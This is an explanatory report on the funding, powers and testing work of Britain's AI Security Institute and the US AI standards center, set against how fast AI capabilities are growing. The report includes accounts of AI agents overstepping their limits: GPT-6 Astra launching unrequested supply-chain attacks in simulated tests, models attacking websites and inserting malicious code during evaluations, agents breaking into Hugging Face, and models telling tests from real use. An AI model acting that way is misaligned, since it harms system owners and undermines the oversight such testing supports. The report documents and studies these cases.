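# Funding for AI governance institutions, and whether they can keep pace with AI capabilities

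## What the institutions do, and what keeping pace would mean

AI governance institutions are bodies that test, supervise, audit or set rules for the developers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most are very new. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have since set up or announced their own, and the European Union opened an AI Office in May 2024 to enforce its AI Act. The best known of these bodies deal chiefly with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments, donors and the companies themselves pay for the institutions' work. The models change so quickly that this funding may not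 pay for enough work soon enough.

### Who does what

The bodies differ most in what they can make a company do. An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Britain has the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI in October 2026. Such institutes usually have no power to compel anybody, so they test what developers agree to show them.

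As a regulator, the EU AI Office can require makers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents, and it can run its own evaluations of the models. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

An international panel summarises what researchers know for governments, but does no testing of its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) did this with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and by design it recommended no policies. The remaining institutions are private evaluators. The most important for measuring capability is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which works inside companies at their invitation.

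Together, these bodies do four jobs. They produce evidence about models. They set standards for tests and safeguards. They supervise developers, checking over months and years whether they do what they promised or what the law requires. They also respond when something goes wrong, by finding out what happened and, if they have the power, ordering a change. Funding the production of evidence does not ensure that the other jobs get done. An institute can publish excellent evidence about a dangerous model without having any means of stopping its release, and a regulator that can impose large fines may lack the engineers to tell whether it should. Bengio and colleagues observed in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

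### Reading a funding figure

Funding totals can be compared only after accounting for the number of years they cover. Canada gave its institute CA$50 million over five years, while Singapore invests S$10 million a year in its own. The two currencies are fairly close in value, so the two institutes get about the same amount each year.

The amount a government requests can also differ from the appropriation, which is the money its legislature votes to provide. In American usage, an authorisation only permits later spending and provides no cash. The US AI Safety Institute received $10 million in March 2024, and when the Biden administration asked for more, Congress responded with cuts. Counting requests as funding would therefore have made the institute appear to be growing.

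Some support comes as computing credits, which reduce costs but cannot be used to pay salaries, and which often come from the company being examined. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for an assessment it carried out inside Anthropic in 2026, but that Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models. METR used most of them for data analysis.

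Finally, a testing body's own budget can be hard to distinguish from that of a national AI programme. India's institute may draw on 20 crore (200 million) rupees that the government set aside for the safety strand of its IndiaAI Mission. A comparison that credits the institute with the Mission's whole budget includes money for other strands, which will not fund testing.

### The pacing problem

Concern that regulation lags behind technology predates the current AI boom. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem, in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). The phrase goes back to his university's Pacing Project, which produced the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*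 (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argued that the gap widens because technology speeds up while legislatures gridlock and regulation becomes rigid, leaving some technologies under obsolete rules and others under none. In one of his examples, the US Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising it. His remedies included sunset clauses, faster rule-making, and independent institutions that follow a single issue. An AI safety institute comes close to the last of these, because it can rewrite its tests without waiting for a parliament.

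Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a deeper problem, the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, nobody can foresee its social effects. Once the effects are plain, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Research funders tend to dwell on the first half of the dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front blog's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). The dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although the blog treats them as more or less the same. Even a regulator who could act overnight would not know what to do in the early years. Evaluations are an attempt to get that knowledge sooner. Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the dilemma, but testing a finished model for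 a given ability is a more modest task than predicting what the model will do to society.

In Bengio and colleagues' AI-specific version of the dilemma, governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed to serious harm. The historical record is less bleak than either version of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites civil aviation and air pollution as cases where control caught up. Regulators did best where they understood how the harm came about, or where engineers could build caution into equipment and routine. They did worse with newly identified mechanisms of harm and with capabilities that are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI looks much more like these harder cases.

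### How fast the models are changing

METR's time horizon is the most quoted measure. METR records how long human experts take to complete a set of software tasks, gives AI agents the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the shorter task length at which an agent would succeed 80% of the time.

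METR initially estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated 14 of METR's 33 models on a larger set of tasks and found much faster recent growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets the new figures as growth of about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. Tenfold annual growth means doubling about every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time at four months.

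These rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The check did not cover the possible bias from stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contain few tasks long enough to challenge such a model.

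*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a further METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models lagged where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Designing evaluations is a large part of what governance institutions do, and they cannot yet hand it over to the models.

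Records of everyday work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents working alone at the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and argues that the gap is growing. He is right about the level, since a roughly even chance of completing a few hours' work is far short of 12 hours. The case for slow growth is weaker. In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at a constant, though low, success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's own comparison, which uses an 80% success rate and starts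 in June, finds much slower growth than the forecasts implied.

A broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is sensitive to method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement,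 and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low to begin with.

So the safest reading is that AI's ability at well-specified, checkable work is doubling about every four months, and that its ability at messier work is well behind. Even that pace is awkward for funders, because a four-year budget settlement would span about twelve doublings if the trend lasted that long.

### What to measure

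"Keeping pace" needs to refer to something one can count, most obviously the delay between a model's release and its independent test. Ideally, the evaluator tests the model before its release. Reviews of a company's internal models show how long careful work can take. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. That is nearly one doubling, and in the meantime Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. But a quick test can miss a dangerous ability altogether, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

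Another measure of keeping pace is the share of leading models that anyone outside the company tests. The difficulty is that the total should include models that companies have not released. The Indian Express lists three models that Anthropic trained between July and October 2026 and had not released, and these were behind much of the acceleration that METR described. An institute could test every model on the market and still cover a shrinking share of the models that exist.

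Depth of access matters as much as coverage. An evaluator with shallow access reads what a company publishes and sends questions to the finished model. METR had deeper access at Anthropic, where the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw data on unreleased models. This let them learn things the public report didn't show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2", whereas in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. But deep access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic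 co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons may well be sound, but outsiders still have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

The remaining measure is the delay between an incident and an official response. Its length depends heavily on whether one counts from the event, its discovery or its disclosure, and on whether one counts to a minister's statement, a formal demand for documents or an order that changes what a company does. The measure excludes a company's own reaction. OpenAI, for example, recorded faster growth in staff time on safety after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but that does not show how quickly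 any authority responded.

### Rate and level

All these measures can improve while an institution remains far too small. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. If capability grows faster than control, G widens. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have margin to spare, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, as the two authors acknowledge, so the formula is an aid to thought and nobody can calculate it.

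Suppose that testing frontier models properly takes 100 people and an institute has 10. If both numbers double every year, the institute grows as fast as its task, but after three years the task needs 800 people and the institute has 80. It still covers a tenth of the work, and the shortfall has grown from 90 people to 720. An institute that started with 150 people could grow more slowly than the task for a while and still have enough staff.

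No one has established how many more testers are needed when the time horizon doubles. It might be far fewer than twice as many, since evaluators can reuse software and automate routine checks. But long tasks are expensive to build, because a human expert has to work through a forty-hour task to confirm its length.

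## Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government-backed body in its field, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But it has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. In September 2026, it lost early access to new American models because of a White House request, and a larger budget could not have prevented the loss.

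### What it has to spend

The institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to *Nate Burnikell*, a government biography of the institute's chief strategy officer. The government gave the taskforce £100 million in start-up funding in 2023, which is a poor guide to the institute's annual spending. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported its funding as £66 million per financial year.

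*«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, an article on the Greek news site reporter.gr, reports that the government allocated £240 million to the institute in 2025 and that the institute's yearly budget is about £66 million. The two figures are consistent if the £240 million covers several years. It would come to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four.

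The £240 million is probably a four-year total, so adding the £66 million to it would count the same money twice. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an MP's article in Pearls and Irritations, claims that the British institute gets 16 times as much as Australia's, which has A$30 million over four years. At about two Australian dollars to the pound, 16 times A$30 million is £240 million.

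On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this sum, though it lists £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute and £10 million a year for research on jobs. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget confirmed the £120 million, again without a period.

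If the existing £66 million a year continues and the new money is spread over four years, the institute will have £96 million a year. If the new money is spread over three years, it will have £106 million a year, a rise of about 60%. If the government spends it all in one year, the budget will rise to £186 million and then fall back, which would make it hard to use the increase to hire permanent staff.

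The institute's website also cites priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but that figure covers national supercomputing programmes and shouldn't be counted in the institute's budget. The website lists more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers as well. The institute's grants for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, now come to £27 million. That money pays for research the institute can use later, but it doesn't add testers.

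Published staff numbers differ because they count different people. The institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff, with separate teams for policy, operations and strategy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, describes growth over two years "from dozens to hundreds of staff". These figures can both be true if "hundreds" includes everyone. The technical figure is the better guide to how many models the institute can test, though it includes people who do research instead of testing.

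### The rest of the October package

Very little of the other AI money in the Budget will pay for examining AI developers. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million for AI security. This includes the institute's £120 million, £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for a "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. These other defences against attack may well be worth having and could reduce the damage from a dangerous model, but none of them shows whether a company's next model is safe to release.

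techUK's list leaves out one item that comes closer to oversight. Professional Security reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. How much the unit can find out will depend on whether it can demand logs and documents from developers, or has to ask for them as the institute does.

The biosecurity funding includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) mistakenly gives the sum in euros, but its dollar equivalent, $134 million, matches the one for £100 million in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

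OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. According to the government's description, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, with access and technical support. At face value, the two companies could contribute twice as much as the taxpayer. The cost to them may be much lower, because a company that gives away use of its own model forgoes the price but pays only the running cost.

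The credits raise a question of independence because both companies submit models to the government's testers. A laboratory that builds its research around a supplier's models has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier, because it would lose its tools, and perhaps years of work, if the relationship broke down. Credits also influence what researchers study, since they can be spent only on the issuing company's models. Ministers who have announced a £200 million gift may also be less keen for another part of government to publish an embarrassing report about the donors.

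How serious this is depends on what the lab does. It will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, and the government has not asked it to approve anyone's models. The credits go to the lab, not the institute, and having two rival suppliers makes the lab less dependent on either. But its research will cover biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", so the lab could eventually find that a supplier's model helps people do something dangerous, which would put it in an awkward position.

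The government has come closest to an answer by saying that the lab will be an independent non-profit, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from academia, industry and the third sector. That covers who will run the lab, but not who decides whether to publish a finding that would hurt a supplier, or whether the supplier could then withdraw the credits. Terms on those two points would settle the matter, and the government could still write them into the agreements.

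*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls for a stricter separation. Drawing on interviews with 14 experts, it argues that an international body should watch for AI systems operating outside human control, and that sustained funding from outside the industry would help this monitoring more than any other structural change. This argument concerns bodies that monitor AI companies' products, so it applies more directly to the institute than to the lab.

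People have also moved between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a senior role at Anthropic and initially planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a 4 September letter from the committee's chair to the AI minister, called this a clear conflict of interest. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) shows that he had left the chair by 7 September. In October, speaking for Anthropic, he praised the new lab. These ties are a reason to publish the terms of the credits, though they don't show that anyone improperly influenced the lab's design.

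### How a pre-release test works

Developers submit models for testing voluntarily, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* notes. By early 2026, the institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Because developers choose when to hand over a model, they largely decide how much time the testers get.

The testers then choose tasks. The institute's research areas include cyber attacks, the strength of safeguards, alignment, and autonomy, which covers whether a model could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. In a simple test, they might ask the model questions and grade its answers. To test an agent (a model that can use software tools and act over many steps), they put it in a simulated environment, give it a goal and record what it does. The institute has published Inspect, one of its tools for running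 such tests, so that other researchers can use and build on it.

Testers also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. Developers' safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, while testing with them shows how hard they are to get past. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safe to sell, but it would be dangerous if someone stole it without them.

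The testers must also decide how much computing power to use, because an agent that can work for longer or try again more often will usually get further. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the institute told policymakers to read every estimate of cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it, and warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". For example, if a run of the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network stops at step 15, the model may have reached the limit of its ability or only of its computing budget. A test with a small budget can't show which, so it can make the model look safer than it is.

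This is the best argument for the extra £120 million, but money solves only part of the problem. Leading commercial models usually run on their developers' own systems, so for the longest tests the institute needs developers to give it enough access to the model, as well as permission to test it.

After testing a model, the institute reports privately to the developer. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister now responsible for AI said that the institute's testing had identified many vulnerabilities in AI models, and that its close work with the companies allowed them to share information and reduce risks (Narayan, 2026). Some of the vulnerabilities could reportedly have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Private reporting makes sense because publishing an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers, but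 it also means outsiders can't see how many of the institute's recommendations the companies reject.

The institute publishes its findings as the last step, if at all, and may do so after the model's release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the institute published its results on 28 September. The test could still have influenced OpenAI's decisions before the release, but customers and other governments didn't have the findings for the first 25 days.

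### What the tests have found

The Astra results show how much can depend on the set-up. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and gave it work in a full simulation. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target trusts. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets lay outside the model's assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives a rate of 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

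No real system was at risk, and customers do not get Astra without its classifiers. The rate also doesn't measure how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because testers build simulations to offer opportunities for bad behaviour. The comparison between the models is more informative. The later model went beyond its instructions more than four times as often, and greater skill alone doesn't fully explain that, since a skilled model could also have stayed within its task.

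The institute had published similar evidence in August 2026, in a report on 122 agent runs. According to reporter.gr, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacking websites and trying to insert malicious code. Such findings change the purpose of testing. The older worry was that a criminal might use a capable model, which a developer can address by blocking dangerous requests, but this helps much less if the model starts an attack without being asked.

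Some of the institute's results reach people outside the industry quickly. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, two ministers drew on the institute's tests of it in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They told companies that AI could now find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, which had previously required rare expertise. That is fast for a government, and it would have been difficult if the institute had not already had the model.

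The institute also does research that isn't tied to a particular release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them. In a separate study, researchers trained models further to persuade people about politics. The training made the models up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate, a result that a company would have little commercial reason to publish about its own product.

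### Losing access, and getting it back

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable, both Anthropic models, before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Less than three months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* describes this as the first time Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both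 companies to keep the new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

A US official defended the request by saying that the developers are American companies. According to Mint, the White House wanted time to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. That is a reasonable concern when a model is good at breaking into computers. The request in principle only delays the British test, but a company may release its model as soon as the American test is over, and the British test would then come too late to affect the release decision.

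De Zoete pointed out that the institute had tested Astra before its release and could still test a range of models representing jumps in capability across the industry. Focusing on big jumps is a sensible use of a limited staff as long as the institute chooses which models to test, but in September the White House and the companies chose them.

The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October Narayan announced the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption lasted six weeks at most, but companies released several important models in that time, and nothing in British law would prevent another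 interruption.

The episode also shows that funding isn't enough to secure access, because the best-funded institute in the world lost it. That weakens an argument for larger budgets. The Australian MP wrote that Britain gets early access as a result of its funding. Money probably did help, because a developer has little reason to give a model to people who can't test it properly.

### Law, ministers and staff

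Britain has no statute for frontier AI. In April 2026 the government was asked whether AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities should face independent safety assessments before anyone develops them. Narayan replied for the government that most AI should be regulated at the point of use. This approach works tolerably well for a medical device or a lending decision, where a regulator already exists and it is clear where harm would occur, but badly for a model that does damage during testing, before it has any users.

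Labour MP Anneliese Dodds challenged the voluntary approach in the Commons. Westminster Brief reports that she said the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The example is awkward for the government because Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, listed child sexual abuse among the crimes the institute would study when he explained why it was changing "Safety" to "Security" in its name. Even a perfect test would not have stopped the images unless someone had the power to act on the results. The minister replied to critics that existing rules apply when people use AI, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots under its rules on illegal content, and that voluntary requirements add to these rules.

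After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan promised in his October speech to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government is considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not on the companies whose models carried it out. The government would then learn about the damage without getting the best evidence of its cause, which the developer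 would hold.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent since its foundation, and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly reports that a minister told the Lords that technology was moving faster than at any time in the past hundred years, and that a dedicated AI minister attending Cabinet would help government keep up. Peers worried that the reorganisation would cause a loss of momentum. The move may have made others more willing to listen to the institute, and Narayan's success in Washington is at least consistent with that, but it gave the institute no power to compel developers.

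The institute also changed directors in August. De Zoete, who had helped set it up, replaced an interim director who was returning to the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Meanwhile, a committee of MPs that had asked for a meeting waited almost two months for an answer. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the new director that the date the institute offered fell when Parliament was not sitting. The institute has good reasons to keep much of its evidence confidential, but that makes it depend on such meetings for public trust, and it should have made time for this one.

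Keeping good staff may be harder than any of this. The institute recruits from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their knowledge of how the companies work makes them good at the job, but it also makes the companies want them back. A government body can offer interesting work and early access to the models, but it can't offer shares in a company whose value is rising quickly. The £120 million would help most here if the government let the institute spend much of it on salaries and promised the money for long enough that people could plan a career around it.

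## The US testing center

The US center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. By November 2026 it also had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Yet it ought to be in a stronger position than the British institute, because most leading developers are American and two of them kept models from an ally simply because the White House asked.

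### Three names in three years

The center began as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year President Biden issued an executive order on the safe development of AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency. NIST has long experience of working out how to measure things, which is much of what testing AI involves. NIST isn't a regulator, and the new institute relied on developers' voluntary promises to share details of their models and follow its testing guidelines. In 2024 NIST added a consortium to support this work. It started with about 200 industry partners, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), and later grew to about 280 members. Outsiders know little about what the consortium did, because NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments,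 according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the AI industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) notes that the center now described its subject as the "demonstrable risks" of advanced systems. Its work included studying whether hostile actors could use AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also began analysing Chinese models.

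CAISI continued to test models. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that covered tests before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, and experts from other agencies could take part, in classified settings if necessary. In June Trump signed an order that called on companies to submit new models to the government before release, but this was also voluntary, according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*.

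In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name as well and gave the consortium the goals of AI innovation and adoption. The change is somewhat smaller than the new name suggests, because one of the consortium's six new task groups covers risks and impacts, and another covers chemical and biological security.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The center took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably to comply. The order gave it no new powers. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition. The center's role did change that autumn, because of a separate decision to bring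 its staff closer to the White House.

### The budget

For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress told NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" on the center. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes both phrases from the statement that accompanied the spending bill. Some websites credit the center with the whole $55 million, more than five times its $10 million limit. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the center less without disobeying Congress.

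The administration asked to raise the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives $27 million for the same proposal. The discrepancy seems to come from inflation. NIST requested $73 million for all its AI work, which is $17 million more than it had in 2026, or $16 million more after adjusting the 2026 figure for rising costs. NIST doesn't explain why it starts from $11 million for the center when Congress allowed up to $10 million.

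All the figures below are for a single year, in millions of dollars.

| | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested | 2027, House markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center | up to 10 (NIST counts 11) | 27 or 28 | not itemised by NIST |
| All NIST work on AI | 56 | 73 | not itemised by NIST |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| NIST in total | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The increase would be split between rapid testing of American and foreign models ($11 million) and research and published evaluations ($5 million), which NIST links to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The center would gain 34 posts, though NIST assumes slow hiring will leave it with the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. The best-paid of the new specialists would earn $169,279, so the center, like the British institute, may struggle to compete with AI companies for staff.

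With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on tests of frontier models in 2027, instead of four, and 12 a year from 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI launched five models between them in September 2026 alone, so even the larger budget would pay for public reports on only a minority of new models. The center can test more models than it reports on, but other people can check only the published work.

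The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by $114.7 million, or about 14%. Biotechnology would lose 35% of its budget and quantum science 32%. The biotechnology cut, $20.4 million, is more than the center stands to gain. It could hurt the center indirectly, because testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires biologists as well as programmers. NIST's total budget would fall by much more, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI: the request would end one-off projects that members of Congress had added for their districts and states, and close a programme that supports small manufacturers.

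By mid-June the House had produced its version of the 2027 bill, which gave the laboratories slightly less than the administration had requested but kept the manufacturing programme. The Senate had not yet marked up its own. It is unclear whether Congress has since enacted any 2027 money for the center. On 8 November, more than five weeks into the new fiscal year, ABC News still put the center's funding at $10 million a year.

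Congress usually passes budgets late. The House and Senate finished the 2026 spending bill on 15 January 2026, three and a half months into the fiscal year it was meant to fund. Preparing a budget takes much longer than that delay. In June 2026, NIST was already planning its request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. At the current pace, AI's ability at checkable tasks would double four times in those 16 months.

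In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) sent House appropriators a letter asking them to increase the center's funding. It had 25 co-signatories, including universities, companies and other campaign groups, but did not specify an amount. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies rarely lobby for more funding for a body that tests their products, but a voluntary federal tester may suit OpenAI better than binding rules in many different states.

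### Two bills to put the center into law

Congress has funded the center but has not passed a law establishing it. Two bills introduced in 2026 would establish it in law, making it harder for a president to abolish.

The House Science Committee unanimously advanced its bill on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That totals $120 million over six years, but the center would receive only what Congress appropriated each year, which could be $10 million or nothing. The annual amount is also lower than the $28 million the administration had requested.

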